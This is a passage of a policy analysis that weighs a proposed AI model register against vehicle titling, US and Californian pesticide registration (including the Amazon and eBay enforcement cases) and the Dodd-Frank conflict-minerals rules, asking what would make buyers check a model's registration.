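Chinese app stores check AI filings because the government requires it, but Americans who buy a used car from a stranger check its papers without being required to, because a thief can't pass on ownership he doesn't have. If the car is stolen, the real owner can usually take it back, and the buyer has to try to recover the money from the thief. Hadfield lists cars among the things that governments already register, and they are probably the most familiar precedent for her scheme. But titling, the part of vehicle paperwork that buyers enforce, is separate from registration.

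### Titles, plates and numbers

A title is a state government's certificate of who owns a car. It also names any lender with a claim on the car and carries warnings called brands, such as "salvage" or "flood". Registration is permission to drive the car on public roads, and the plates show the police that the car is registered. A car stored in a barn can have a title but no registration. New York has registered cars since 1901 but issues titles only for cars from the 1973 model year on.

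The vehicle identification number (VIN), which the manufacturer assigns and marks on the vehicle, ties these documents to a particular car. Modern VINs have 17 characters, one of which is calculated from the others so that a computer can catch most typing mistakes. Nearly every state also requires drivers to carry insurance that pays the people they injure.

| Who checks | What they look at | Why they bother |
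|---|---|---|
| Private buyer | Title, VIN, history report | May lose both the car and the money |
| Dealer | The same | Has to resell the car, and answers to the customer if the title is bad |
| Lender | Title | Can't repossess a car that the borrower never owned |
| Insurer | VIN, history | Would overpay for a wreck that it took for a sound car |
| State titling office | Title, national database | Might otherwise give a thief a valid title |
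| Police | Plates, VIN | Want to find stolen cars and wanted drivers |

Car buyers have their own reason to check the title, but not the registration, because a new owner can fix a lapsed registration by paying a fee. The police therefore have to enforce registration. Insurance mostly protects other people, and although almost every state requires it, the industry estimates that about one in seven American drivers went without it in 2022.

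An AI register would record information similar to that in car registration, but its proposers want customers to enforce it the way car buyers enforce titles. A missing registration mainly harms the public rather than the buyer, because the public wants the government to know what is on the market. Without some extra incentive, AI buyers may behave more like uninsured drivers than like people who check the title before buying a used car.

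### Building a national database

Each state keeps its own title records, and for a long time thieves could exploit this by taking cars across state lines. The Anti Car Theft Act of 1992 required a national system for checking titles, the National Motor Vehicle Title Information System (NMVTIS). According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *History* of the system, the department took it over from the Department of Transportation in 1996. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA), a non-profit that represents state officials, runs it.

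When somebody brings an Ohio title to an office in Indiana, the clerk enters the VIN, and the system fetches the record from the last state that issued a title. The clerk compares that record with the paper. If Indiana issues a new title, the system notifies Ohio, which can retire its old one, so the car should have only one active title at a time.

The Justice Department's rule in the Federal Register (2009) describes two frauds that this check should stop. In title washing, a seller takes a flooded or wrecked car to a state that doesn't ask other states about it and gets a title without the brand that marks the damage. In cloning, a thief gives a stolen car the VIN of a legitimate one. Thieves like to use wrecked cars whose titles are still clean because this can more than quadruple their profit.

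Both frauds depended on states that didn't take part in the national title system, and it took decades to bring them all in. GAO's *National Motor Vehicle Title Information System* (1999), a report by Congress's auditors, found that 27 of 47 states were worried about how to pay for it. The U.S. Department of Justice issued its 2009 rule only after a court set a deadline, and by then 13 states were taking part fully. GAO's *Driver and Vehicle Data* (2017) counted 38 of 51, including the District of Columbia. All 51 now provide data and check the system before issuing titles, according to the department's *For States* page.

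AI registers could suffer from the same fraud if countries recognised each other's registrations, as McKernon and colleagues suggest. A developer whose model was suspended in one country could register it in a laxer one and return with a clean entry. NMVTIS deals with this by keeping every brand that any state has ever applied to a car, and linked AI registers would need to keep suspensions in the same way. Even then, developers could use any country that stayed out of the system to get a clean entry. Criminals sought out the American states missing from NMVTIS, so the absence of those states did more damage than their share of the country's cars would suggest.

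### How well the title check works

Nobody seems to have measured the database's effect on theft convincingly. Dukovich, Cooper and colleagues (2001), in *National Motor Vehicle Title Information System Cost-Benefit Analysis*, forecast benefits of $4 billion to $11.3 billion a year, but only if every state took part and the system was 100 per cent effective. Across a range of scenarios, they put the net benefits for 2001 to 2006 at between $0.6 billion and $9.5 billion. In the 2009 rule, the Justice Department cited one participating state where thefts had fallen by 17 per cent and another that had broken up a ring with more than 250 cloned cars. The states reported these successes themselves, and thefts might have fallen anyway. Thieves who want a car for a night or for its parts don't need a title, and thefts nationwide passed one million a year in 2022 and 2023, by the insurance industry's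 count, when the database already covered nearly every title.

The evidence on washed titles is a bit better. Experian, which sells vehicle histories, found that more than 185,000 titles lost a brand when they were moved to another state in the first half of 2008. WardsAuto's *Many Damaged Vehicles Are Sold With Clean Bill of Health* puts that at more than 15 per cent of damaged vehicles. Its rival Carfax estimated that nearly 800,000 used cars on the road might have washed titles, according to Vehicle Remarketing's *Emerging Scam Plagues Nearly 800,000 Used-Cars* (2014). Both companies profit from buyers' worries. Their figures measure different things, so they can't show a trend.

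More recent figures suggest that the database mostly corrects honest mistakes. According to AAMVA's *National Motor Vehicle Title Information System 2024 Annual Report*, Texas recovered 23,761 missing or incorrect brands in the year to September 2024. In 18,916 of those cases, or about 80 per cent, a clerk had overlooked a brand printed on the old document. Only 2,617 were out-of-state titles that lacked the brand, as a washed title would.

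False alarms are common too. Wisconsin's staff looked into 1,892 mismatches and cancelled or stopped 162 titles, about one in twelve. Indiana listed 2,685 possible clones but thinks most were probably data-entry errors. Companies checking an AI register should likewise expect most mismatches to come from mistyped identifiers or out-of-date entries.

The check is cheap. The system cost about $11.7 million to run that year and handled more than 269 million state transactions, or roughly four cents each, not counting what the states spend on their own computers.

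### Who reports and who looks

The database also depends on reports from businesses that gain little from it. Insurers have to report cars they have written off, and anyone who handles five or more junk or salvage vehicles a year has to report those. The reports help others. Connecticut, for example, found 704 vehicles that somebody had reported as junk before it issued new titles for them.

Many yards don't report. Justice Department officials told GAO that some businesses take a "come and get me" stance. Between 2012 and 2017 the department fined eight businesses a total of about $2.1 million and resolved more than 200 other cases without penalties. It had no dedicated budget for enforcement. PRIA's *Justice Department Restarts Car Title Fraud Prevention System*, a summary of an official notice, lists 50,383 registered reporting entities, of which 21,612 have ever filed a report. Some of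 the others may handle too few cars to be required to report, but they make up more than half of the total, and it is hard to believe that all of them are exempt.

Companies that sell vehicle histories with NMVTIS data had 26 million billed transactions in the 2024 report year, up from 19 million the year before. Most people who look up a car face no fine for skipping the check, but they pay for it because it might save them thousands of dollars.

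Requiring businesses to use only registered AI models would work like a vehicle history report if customers wanted the information, and like salvage yards' reports if they didn't. In the 2024 design, the public part of the register would identify a model but leave out its problems, like a history report that gives a car's VIN but not its flood damage.

### Fake tags in Texas

Letting private businesses issue proof of registration can lead to fraud, as it did in Texas. Until 2025, car dealers there printed temporary paper tags for buyers waiting for their metal plates. A used-car dealer needed a licence to use the state's online tag system. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, one group obtained dealer licences under aliases, one of them a stolen identity, and sold more than 550,000 tags online without selling any cars.

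The Harris County Analyst's Office (2022) found that the number of paper tags issued in the county, which includes Houston, rose from 254,719 in the 2016 financial year to over 2.2 million in 2021. Criminal incidents involving fraudulent tags rose by 306 per cent. ABC13's *New law banning temporary, paper license plates takes effect July 1* (2025) cites 2021 data showing at least 1.8 million cars without real plates in Texas, which has over 20 million registered vehicles. The state was losing $125 million a year in registration fees.

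In 2022 a police officer, Brandon Tsai, died in a crash while chasing a car with fraudulent plates. The next year the Texas Legislature voted to abolish most paper tags from July 2025. Its *Bill Analysis C.S.H.B. 718* describes the controls on the metal plates that dealers now issue instead. The state can cap how many plates a dealer gets, based on its sales, and shut a fraudulent dealer out of the database. Police can look up in real time who received each plate. CBS News' *Texas law to replace temporary paper license plates with metal ones* (2025) quotes Daniel Scesney, the police chief who pushed for the change, as saying "you can't email a metal tag", though he conceded that criminals might fake metal plates.

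Criminals have adapted, as he expected. Eight months later, a Houston-area constable told Fox 26 Houston that the new plates had helped a great deal but that his office was seeing more stolen ones (*Texas 'Ghost Car' crackdown*, 2026). Other criminals cover a stolen plate with a printed sticker (Fox 26 Houston, *Texas got rid of paper tags*, 2026). This evidence does not include a count of fake plates before and after the ban. Still, a stolen plate is easier to catch than a bought tag, because a camera can flag a plate registered to a silver sedan when it appears on a black SUV.

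A scheme like the Texas dealers' could also arise with AI. If companies that alter a registered model could certify that the original registration covers their version, somebody would set up a company to sell certificates. Digital signatures wouldn't prevent this, because the company would be authorised to issue certificates, just as the Texas group had real licences and didn't need to forge anything. Like Texas, the register office could vet the companies that issue certificates, limit how many each can issue and investigate any that suddenly issues thousands. These measures might work less well for AI, because an AI certificate is a file that people can email.

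### Where the comparison breaks down

A car is a single object, so if two cars have the same VIN, at least one of them is a fake. But thousands of companies can lawfully run identical copies of an AI model, so a duplicate identifier isn't evidence that any copy is unlawful. The identifiers in the 2024 design would be more like a make and year than a VIN. A developer could make copied numbers detectable by giving each paying customer a different one, but this wouldn't work for a model that anyone can download anonymously.

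People also drive cars in public, so the police can read a plate without the owner's help. Outsiders can't see a model that sorts invoices on a company's own server. Officials could make public chatbots display an identifier, as China does, and test whether the identified model is answering. For internal uses, they would have to rely on inspections, whistleblowers or the supplier's records.

Copying is a harder problem for a model registry. A car's owner will notice a theft and call the police, but copying published weights takes nothing from anyone, so nobody complains. Stolen weights are a partial exception, because the developer has a strong reason to look for them and may sue a company that uses them.

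The biggest difference from vehicle titling is that a company can keep using an unregistered model after buying it, and the model works as well as a registered one. The buyer loses out only if officials catch the company or if the law makes some benefit depend on using a registered model.

### Giving AI buyers a reason to check

A legislature could let a customer reclaim what it had paid that year for a model that turned out to be unregistered or lost its registration, but only if the customer had looked the model up before buying. Suppose a company pays $500,000 a year and one model in 200 has one of these problems each year. The right to a refund is then worth up to $2,500 a year, five times the expected fine of $500 for skipping the check in the earlier example, and it doesn't depend on an inspector visiting the company. But the company could collect only if the seller had the money, and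 a company that downloaded the model for free would have nothing to reclaim.

The law could also help companies that check the register. If a model harmed somebody, a court could presume that the company had chosen it with reasonable care. This would matter to a hospital or a lender, which might well face such claims, but hardly at all to an advertising agency.

It may be better for each registry entry to carry a few public warnings, like the brands on vehicle titles. These could include "suspended in another country", "developer has withdrawn this version" or "serious security flaw, update available". Officials would publish only the brands, so developers' disclosures could stay confidential. Some developers would object to the publicity, and a wrong brand could ruin a small developer, so they would need a quick way to contest it. But purchasing managers would have a reason to check the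 registry even if the government never fined anyone.

The duty would lead to some checks without further laws. Companies already look for awkward software licences when they buy another firm, and they would look for unregistered models too, since they would have to replace them. Banks might do the same before lending to a business that depends on a single model. These checks would give a start-up that hopes to be bought a good reason to keep accurate records, but not a family firm that never borrows and doesn't plan to sell.

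## What does pesticide registration show?

Pesticides, another of Hadfield's precedents, are a harder test of her scheme than cars. A used-car buyer has good reason to check the title, but someone buying roach powder has almost no reason to check whether it is registered, because an unregistered powder may work just as well and cost less. A company buying an AI model is in much the same position as the powder buyer. The American pesticide law, the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA), dates from 1947, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) keeps the register. But FIFRA puts the duty to check registration on sellers, not on users.

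### What sellers and users may not do

The U.S. Code prohibits distributing or selling a pesticide that the EPA hasn't registered, or whose registration it has cancelled or suspended. It also prohibits selling a pesticide whose composition differs from the one on file. The label must carry the registration number, and the product must not be "misbranded". Under the definitions in the U.S. Code's *Insecticides and Environmental Pesticide Control*, that term covers a product that imitates another pesticide or is sold under its name.

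The main offence for users is "to use any registered pesticide in a manner inconsistent with its labeling". This covers only registered products, so a farmer who sprays a registered weedkiller on a crop that the label doesn't allow breaks the rule, but a farmer who sprays an unregistered one doesn't. Other laws may apply if the spray poisons somebody or contaminates food. The EPA can limit the use of unregistered pesticides by regulation, and it can order anyone holding an illegal pesticide to stop using it. Users therefore usually have no federal duty to avoid a particular unregistered product until they receive an order.

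California goes further by making it unlawful to possess or use an unregistered pesticide, with some exceptions (Food and Agricultural Code, section 12995).

| Action | Federal law | California |
|---|---|---|
| Selling an unregistered pesticide | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| Using an unregistered pesticide | Generally lawful unless the EPA has restricted it | Generally unlawful |
| Using a registered pesticide against its label | Unlawful | Unlawful |

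California's rule is the closest parallel to the duty that Hadfield wants for AI, and it sensibly treats lapsed registrations differently from cancelled or suspended ones. Under regulations published by the California Department of Pesticide Regulation (2024), dealers can sell a product for two years after its registration lapses, and people who bought it in time can use it up. If officials have cancelled or suspended the registration, possessing the product is unlawful unless their order allows it. An AI register would need a similar distinction between models whose developers forgot a twice-yearly update and models that turned out to be dangerous.

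Federal penalties are also lighter for small users. The U.S. Code, as enacted, allows fines of up to $5,000 per offence for sellers and commercial applicators (mostly professional pest controllers). Farmers and other private users are fined only if they break the law again after a warning or an earlier citation. This would be a fair way to treat a bakery that uses an unregistered chatbot, but a calculating company could abuse it. If the company saved $200,000 a year with an unregistered model and had a 10 per cent chance of being caught each year, it could expect to save about $2 million before its first warning.

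### The supplier's guaranty

Under FIFRA, a shop that unknowingly sells an unregistered pesticide escapes the penalty if it bought the product in good faith and in "the same unbroken package", and holds a signed guaranty that the product was registered. The guaranty must come from the registrant or from the US resident who supplied the product, and the penalty then falls on whoever signed it.

Both of the law's conditions would suit AI. A guaranty from somebody in the country gives officials a person they can punish, which a warranty from an anonymous reseller of API access does not. The equivalent of an unbroken package would be a file whose fingerprint still matched the registered one. A company that altered the model would lose the defence and be responsible for the result.

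FIFRA also exempts carriers that are lawfully shipping a pesticide, if they let officials copy their records. An AI law could treat internet providers the same way, so they wouldn't have to inspect everything they transmit.

### The safety test

A pesticide registration is effectively a licence. Under the registration section of the U.S. Code, the applicant files the complete formula, the proposed label and every claim it will make for the product, and the EPA can ask for full test results. The agency approves the product only if the formula supports the claims, the label is lawful and the product will do its job without "unreasonable adverse effects on the environment". The product must also be safe enough when people use it in the ordinary way, even if that differs from the label.

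An EPA number means that officials have evaluated the pesticide, but a number on Hadfield's register would only mean that the developer had filed its disclosures. Buyers who know the word "registered" from pesticides or medical devices could easily assume that a registration logo on an AI product means officials have evaluated it.

The EPA also has to publish the data behind a registration within 30 days, except for protected secrets, while AI developers' disclosures would stay confidential. Pesticide companies can accept publication partly because a competitor who reads their tests can't immediately use them to register its own product.

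If an AI register ever required tests, FIFRA's procedures for requiring new data and sharing its cost would be worth copying. When the EPA decides that it needs more data on a registered pesticide, it notifies every company that has registered it. Each company has 90 days to show that it is taking steps to get the data, or it risks having its registration suspended. The companies can share the cost. An AI office could do the same when one developer discovered a danger that others hadn't tested for.

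The EPA can also register a new pesticide ingredient conditionally while the company finishes its studies, if using it in the meantime is in the public interest and won't cause unreasonable harm. An AI office could do the same only if it could judge which models were safe to use before their studies were finished.

### Who pays when somebody copies a product

The EPA doesn't make every company repeat the same animal studies. If a new product is identical or substantially similar to a registered one, or differs only in ways that wouldn't significantly increase the risk, the agency reviews the application faster, and the applicant can often rely on the first company's data.

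Suppose a company submits its studies on a new ingredient in 2018 and gets the first registration in 2020. Until 2030, nobody else can rely on those studies without its permission. From then until 2033, fifteen years after the studies were submitted, a competitor can rely on them if it offers to pay. If the two companies can't agree on a price, an arbitrator sets one, and the EPA doesn't delay the competitor's registration during the dispute. After 2033 the data are free to use. The ten years of exclusive use can be extended by up to three years if the first company registers enough minor uses.

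Other newcomers have it easier. A company that buys a registered pesticide and mixes it into its own product doesn't have to supply or pay for data on what it bought. As Bergeson & Campbell's *The Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act Frequently Asked Questions* explains, a distributor can also sell a product as the registrant's agent, under a supplemental registration. These arrangements could be a pattern for derivative models:

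| Pesticide business | What it needs | Possible AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Distributor selling as the registrant's agent | Supplemental registration | Reseller offering a registered model under its own label |
| Manufacturer mixing a purchased, registered ingredient into its product | Its own registration, but no data on the ingredient | Company that licenses a registered model and trains it further |
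| Competitor making a similar product itself | Its own registration, with permission or payment for protected data | Company that builds a close imitation of a registered model |

FIFRA's test for a copy is whether the differences increase the risk. This is a better test than the European Commission's, which is based on how much computing power a modifier used. The model that researchers retrained on insecure code, for example, would probably fail a risk test. But the test is harder to apply to AI models than to pesticides, because officials would have to test how each version of a model behaves, while a laboratory can measure how much of each chemical is in a bottle.

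A copy of a registered pesticide also isn't registered automatically. Beveridge & Diamond's *FIFRA Enforcement* notes that the EPA treats disinfectants imported from Mexico as unregistered unless their makers have fully complied with FIFRA, even if an equivalent product is registered in the United States. If an AI register were this strict, all 125 unlisted files in the earlier example would be unlawful until somebody registered them or the law exempted them. That rule would be clear, but it would outlaw many harmless compressed copies.

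For now, the rules on paying for data matter less for AI than the rules on copies, because a developer that only discloses what it already knows has no expensive studies to protect. The data rules would matter more if tests became compulsory and small companies wanted to rely on the original developer's results.

### Amazon's warehouses

In February 2018 Amazon agreed to pay $1,215,700 over nearly 4,000 alleged violations of FIFRA, which Le (2018) describes as one of the largest penalties under federal pesticide law. The products included insecticidal chalk, which children can mistake for ordinary chalk. Foreign companies had made and listed the products, but according to EPA's *Amazon Services LLC FIFRA Settlement* (2018), Amazon had stored them in its warehouses, packed them and shipped them, which made it a distributor.

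The penalty came to about $300 per alleged violation and was about nine times the roughly $130,000 that, according to another EPA announcement, Amazon refunded to customers. The penalty was trivial for Amazon, but enforcement still changed its practices. After stop-sale orders in August 2015 and January 2016, Amazon removed the products, barred foreign sellers from selling pesticides and built a computer screening system backed by trained staff. The settlement required anyone who wanted to sell pesticides on the site to pass an online course.

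Illegal products came back anyway. EPA's *Stop Sale, Use, or Removal Orders issued to Amazon.com Services LLC* lists further orders in 2019 and 2020, the second covering more than 30 products. In February 2021 the agency added 70 more, according to Pest Management Professional. Amazon had more than 350 million different products, so this doesn't prove that its screening was poor. But the EPA relied partly on tips and complaints to find the illegal ones, so the marketplace's own checks weren't enough. AI developers that have gone to the trouble of registering would also have a reason to report competitors that haven't.

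States have pursued Amazon too. The California Department of Pesticide Regulation's *Amazon Will Pay State Nearly $5M for Illegal Pesticide Sales in CA* describes a $4.97 million agreement. Most of that was unpaid sales fees and late penalties, and $1.28 million was civil penalties linked to sales of unregistered pesticides. Amazon also had to register as a pesticide broker.

### The eBay ruling

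The government did much worse against eBay, which doesn't store or ship what people sell on its site. In June 2020 the EPA ordered eBay to stop selling more than 40 pesticide products, and the *Amended Stop Sale, Use, or Removal Order issued to eBay Inc* added 170 in 2021. The government said some products from the first order were still on sale. The Justice Department sued in September 2023, alleging that eBay had unlawfully distributed or sold at least 23,000 pesticide products.

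Judge Orelia Merchant (2024), in *United States v. eBay Inc*, dismissed the case. She held that a company can only "sell" something it has title to or physically possesses, and eBay neither owned nor held the pesticides. The government argued that eBay marketed the listings, took the payments and guaranteed delivery, but she thought these services only gave buyers and sellers a more efficient place to trade. Since eBay hadn't sold the pesticides, it couldn't have violated the order to stop selling them. FIFRA also bans *distributing* unregistered pesticides, but the government hadn't argued that eBay did this, so she left the question open.

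Better drafting alone wouldn't have saved the case. The government had also sued over paint strippers containing methylene chloride, under a chemicals law with a broader definition of distribution. Merchant found that eBay could plausibly have broken that law, but she dismissed the claim because of Section 230, a liability shield for online services that app stores might also invoke. In her view, the government was trying to hold eBay liable for leaving up other people's listings, and eBay's automatic messages and payment software didn't make it responsible for what was illegal about those listings.

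The National Law Review reports that the government appealed but moved to drop the appeal in April 2025. The dismissal therefore stands, according to Sidley's *EPA Drops Suit Against eBay* (2025), though a trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other courts.

Four months later, the Second Circuit took a narrower view of the immunity in *United States v. EZ Lynk* (2025). EZ Lynk sells a system through which drivers can install programs that disable their cars' emission controls. The trial judge had applied Section 230 because other people write the programs. The appeals court revived the case because, as Sidley's *Second Circuit Clarifies Scope of Communications Decency Act Immunity* (2025) explains, the government had adequately alleged that EZ Lynk "directly and materially contributed to" the illegal software. The ruling concerned only the government's allegations, and EZ Lynk could still win.

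A site that shares AI models would probably argue that it is like eBay, because other people upload the files and descriptions. Its position is a little weaker than eBay's because it holds copies of the files, but Section 230 might still protect it. A site that helped people remove a model's safeguards would look more like EZ Lynk. Congress could exempt a duty to check the register from Section 230, but a state couldn't.

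The duty on buyers largely avoids this problem. A bank that used an unregistered model to sort invoices would be liable for its own conduct, not for publishing someone else's information. A cloud company that runs a model on its own computers and charges for the answers also seems closer to Amazon, which stores goods in its warehouses, than to eBay.

### How much gets through

Seizures are easier to count than the illegal pesticides that get past officials. In the 2025 financial year, the EPA refused entry to 469 shipments under FIFRA and blocked nearly 1.4 million pounds of illegal pesticides in total, according to its *Enforcement and Compliance Assurance Results for FY 2025*. If nearly all of that weight was in the refused shipments, they averaged about 3,000 pounds each. Border checks can catch shipments that large, but a parcel of roach powder is much easier to miss, and a downloaded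 model doesn't pass through a port at all.

Smuggling can also go on for years. In August 2025 a court sentenced a California couple who had helped smuggle unapproved pesticides and veterinary drugs from Mexico since at least December 2018. They had to forfeit $2.19 million.

In 2017 the EU's intellectual property office estimated that legitimate pesticide makers lose about €1.3 billion a year in sales to counterfeits, nearly 14 per cent of the total. The figure is rough because the office inferred it from the gap between expected and actual sales. Counterfeits are also only one kind of illegal pesticide.

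Physical shops also sell illegal products. Beveridge & Diamond reports that a large national retailer agreed to pay $3,066,724 in May 2025, partly over unregistered pesticides. Indian Chemical News' *EPA cracks down on unregistered pesticides in Texas stores* (2026) describes orders against several shops and wholesalers in Houston and San Antonio. The EPA's FIFRA penalties were small for a national market. They came to more than $10.6 million for the year, compared with a record $12.43 million in 2021, according to the National Law Review.

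### Europe's "no data, no market" rule

The EU's REACH regulation applies a similar principle to chemicals in general, under the slogan "no data, no market". As McKernon and colleagues explain, companies that make or import more than one tonne of a substance a year in the EU must register it and provide data on its uses and toxicity. The most worrying substances need special authorisation.

REACH gives buyers a reason to prefer registered suppliers without fining buyers who don't check for registration. A German paint factory that buys five tonnes of a pigment from a French manufacturer can rely on the manufacturer's registration. If it buys directly from China, it becomes the importer and has to register the pigment itself, unless the Chinese manufacturer has appointed a representative in the EU to do so. Most factories would rather buy from a supplier that has already registered the pigment.

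An AI law could likewise make any business that brings in an unregistered foreign model responsible for registering it. This would be harder for the business than for a chemical importer, who can send a sample to a laboratory. The business would have to get the training figures from the developer or stop using the model.

Small orders mostly escape registration under REACH because of the one-tonne threshold, though bans on particular ingredients still apply. In a joint project on online sales, reported by the European Chemicals Agency in 2021, national inspectors found that most of the products they checked broke chemicals rules. Inspectors tend to choose products they already suspect, and these checks largely covered banned ingredients and missing hazard warnings. The results are therefore poor evidence of how many substances lack a registration, but they do suggest that online sellers are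 a weak point in Europe too.

### Licensed dealers and professional users

Pesticide law controls the strongest products most tightly because it requires both sellers and buyers to have permission. In Washington state, sellers of highly regulated pesticides need a licence and must record who buys them, and buyers of the most dangerous ones also need a licence (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2021). Amazon paid the state $2.5 million over thousands of sales that bypassed these rules between 2013 and 2020.

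A licence also gives officials power over sellers in other states. The California Department of Pesticide Regulation's *California Takes Action Against Pesticide Dealer for Illegal Sales* (2026) describes a two-year investigation of Keystone Pest Solutions, an Idaho dealer that repeatedly sold restricted pesticides illegally and failed to check buyers' identification numbers. California fined Keystone nearly $200,000 and took action over its licence, which a dealer can't easily ignore if it wants to keep selling to Californian farms.

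Professional pest controllers have a similar reason to obey, since they buy restricted products repeatedly and need certification to use them. A householder who orders insecticidal chalk once has no licence to lose and may not know that pesticides have to be registered.

Among AI users, banks and hospitals are most like the professional pest controllers, because they already have regulators who can inspect them. A small company that downloads a model for one project is closer to the householder. A cautious legislature could put the duty on regulated companies and cloud hosts first, and warn everyone else before fining them.

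## What did the conflict-minerals rules achieve?

Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act, which the US Congress passed in 2010, requires manufacturers to investigate whether the metals in their products helped to pay for a war in central Africa, and to publish what they find. This is much harder than a shop checking whether the roach powder it sells is registered. The law provides some of the best evidence on what happens when a government tells companies to find out where their supplies come from. Companies did build a system for vetting suppliers, but most of those that investigate still can't say where their minerals were mined. The violence hasn't fallen, and many buyers left the region.

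### What a company has to do

Armed groups in the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) make money from mines, for instance by charging miners to enter. The law covers gold, tin, tungsten and tantalum, which is used in phone capacitors. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates companies that sell shares to the public, wrote the detailed rule. The SEC's *Disclosing the Use of Conflict Minerals* (2012) explains that the rule applies to companies that file reports with the commission and make a product that needs one of these minerals, or hire somebody to make it. A company that only puts its logo on a generic product is exempt.

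Suppose a listed company sells phones. It has to:

1. Ask, in good faith, whether its tantalum might come from the DRC or one of the nine neighbouring countries, or whether it is scrap.
2. If it has no reason to suspect the region, file a short form that gives this answer and describes the inquiry, and post the same description on its website.
3. If it does have reason to suspect the region, trace the mineral's source and the hands it has passed through. The rule calls this "due diligence", and the company must follow a recognised method, such as the OECD's.
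4. File and publish a Conflict Minerals Report on what it found.

None of these steps stops the company from buying anything. If it truthfully reported that a militia ran the mine, it would have obeyed the rule and could go on buying, so Congress was relying on embarrassment to discourage such purchases.

The European Union's version, which has applied since January 2021, covers companies that import the ores or metals above a yearly threshold, such as 100 kilograms for gold. It doesn't cover companies that import finished phones. The European Commission expected it to apply directly to between 600 and 1,000 importers. It doesn't ban purchases either, but importers have to follow the OECD's method and hire outside auditors. It applies to conflict zones anywhere in the world.

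### Why the checking settled on smelters

A phone company buys circuit boards from a firm that buys tantalum capacitors from another firm, and so on back to the mine. Researchers have mapped about 2,800 mines in eastern Congo alone, and one industry representative told Congress's auditors that a company may have about 1,000 suppliers.

Nearly all the ore goes through a limited number of smelters and refineries. GAO's last required report on the rule, *Conflict Minerals* (2024), calls them a "choke point". They are also the last place where anyone can check where the ore came from. *The Real Effects of Supply Chain Transparency Regulation* (Baik, Even-Tov and colleagues, 2024) explains that melting destroys the chemical features that could reveal a metal's origin.

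An industry body, the Responsible Minerals Initiative, audits smelters and publishes a list of those that pass. A phone company uses a standard questionnaire to ask its suppliers which smelters their metal came from, then checks the names against the list. In 2023 about 79 per cent of the companies that filed reports used data from audits like these. The smelters rely partly on schemes at the mines, where workers bag ore from approved sites and attach a numbered tag to each bag.

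The list seems to influence purchases. Baik and colleagues found that more companies bought from a smelter, directly or through suppliers, once it had been certified. But the system leaks at every stage:

- About 42 per cent of the companies that surveyed their suppliers said that some hadn't replied.
- Some suppliers list the smelters for everything they sell, so the phone company can't tell which ones handled its own parts.
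- Some smelters have left the audit programmes, arguing that the rule doesn't cover many of their direct customers.
- In 2022 the campaign group Global Witness reported that the most widely used tagging scheme had passed off ore from unapproved mines, some of them under armed groups' control, as ore from approved ones.

No one in government seems to check the independent audits that some companies file. In 2016 GAO recommended that the Commerce Department assess their accuracy, but by February 2023 the department hadn't done so.

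AI has no exact equivalent of a smelter. Ore starts at thousands of mines, passes through a few smelters and then spreads out again, whereas advanced models start with a few developers, who would already have to register, and spread out from there. A checkpoint in the middle would therefore help mainly with altered copies, which may come from thousands of people. The obvious place for one is a cloud host, because its customers see only a model's answers, much as a phone maker sees only finished metal. An auditor could match each model on the host's computers to an entry in the register and publish a list of hosts that passed. A customer would then check one name instead of dozens, and the host wouldn't have to reveal its suppliers. But like the smelters, hosts could leave the programme unless customers or the law required them to stay.

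### How many companies found the answer

GAO reviewed a random sample of 100 of the 1,017 reports that companies filed in 2023. Of the companies that made the initial inquiry, about 47 per cent said their minerals might have come from the region, 33 per cent couldn't tell, and 15 per cent said their minerals hadn't come from there. Because GAO used a sample, these percentages could be off by up to ten points.

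Most companies then investigated further, and 62 per cent of those still couldn't tell whether their minerals came from the region. Another 33 per cent said their minerals might have come from there. None of the companies that investigated established that their minerals came from somewhere else. This was the tenth year of reporting, so unfamiliarity with the rules can't explain these results.

Only 15 per cent of the companies that investigated said whether their minerals had benefited armed groups, and all of them said no. These answers are hard to trust, because a company whose minerals had benefited armed groups could say that it was unable to determine the answer, and nobody could easily prove otherwise.

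The rule also made it expensive for a company to call its products "DRC conflict free," because the company has to pay for an independent audit. None of the 100 companies used the phrase, and only seven of all 1,017 filed an audit.

An AI buyer would have an easier task than a phone company, because the buyer can look up a model's name in the register, while the phone company has to find out about a mine it has never heard of. The minerals figures are a better guide to harder cases, such as a product containing several models, or a model whose seller doesn't know which model it was based on. If a law accepted "unable to determine" as an answer in those cases, many companies would probably give it.

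### What it cost

The commission expected companies to spend $3 billion to $4 billion initially and $207 million to $609 million a year after that. The actual cost is uncertain. A letter to the president from the House Financial Services Committee (2026), whose Republican leaders want to end the rule, puts it at $709 million and six million hours of staff time. These figures come from an August 2015 newspaper article, so they probably cover little more than the first round of reports. If so, the 1,321 companies that filed in 2014 spent an average of about $540,000 and 4,500 hours, which is more than two people would work full time in a year.

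An opinion article, RealClearWorld's *Mineral Trade Did Not Cause Conflict in the Congo* (2025), says companies have spent billions since the law passed. That is plausible if the yearly cost stayed near the early figure, but the cost probably fell once companies had set up their systems.

Looking up a model would cost far less than complying with the minerals rule. But without AI bills of materials, a company would have to ask every software vendor about every model in every product, as manufacturers ask their suppliers about metal, and that could cost nearly as much as the minerals rule.

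### The buyers who left

A manufacturer could avoid the investigation by making sure none of its metal came from central Africa. *More legislation, more violence?* (Stoop, Verpoorten and van der Windt, 2018) describes how this happened. In 2011 two industry coalitions, whose members included Apple, Dell, Microsoft and Nokia, announced that they had stopped buying from smelters that couldn't prove their minerals were conflict-free. Malaysia Smelting Corporation, which had bought up to 80 per cent of eastern Congo's tin, stopped buying there.

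This cost the manufacturers little. The DRC supplied about 15 per cent of the world's coltan, the ore that contains tantalum, but only a tiny share of the world's tin, tungsten and gold. Chinese buyers, whom the law didn't affect, kept buying tin, tantalum and tungsten ore at a very large discount.

Up to 16 per cent of people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo depend on small-scale mining, and most of them had no say in whether a militia taxed their mine. eCALS's *Unintended consequences in the Democratic Republic of the Congo* describes how Dominic Parker, an economist at the University of Wisconsin, studied the effect on health with his colleagues Jeremy Foltz and David Elsea. In a 2016 paper, they compared infant deaths before and after the law in villages near the targeted mines and in other villages. They estimated that the boycott had more than doubled the probability that an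 infant near those mines would die, possibly because mothers could afford less health care.

A Rwandan minister told Congress in 2015 that the American law had created an "Africa-free" market rather than a conflict-free one. But Congo's president also banned small-scale mining in three eastern provinces from September 2010 to March 2011, and researchers can't fully separate the effects of his ban from those of the law.

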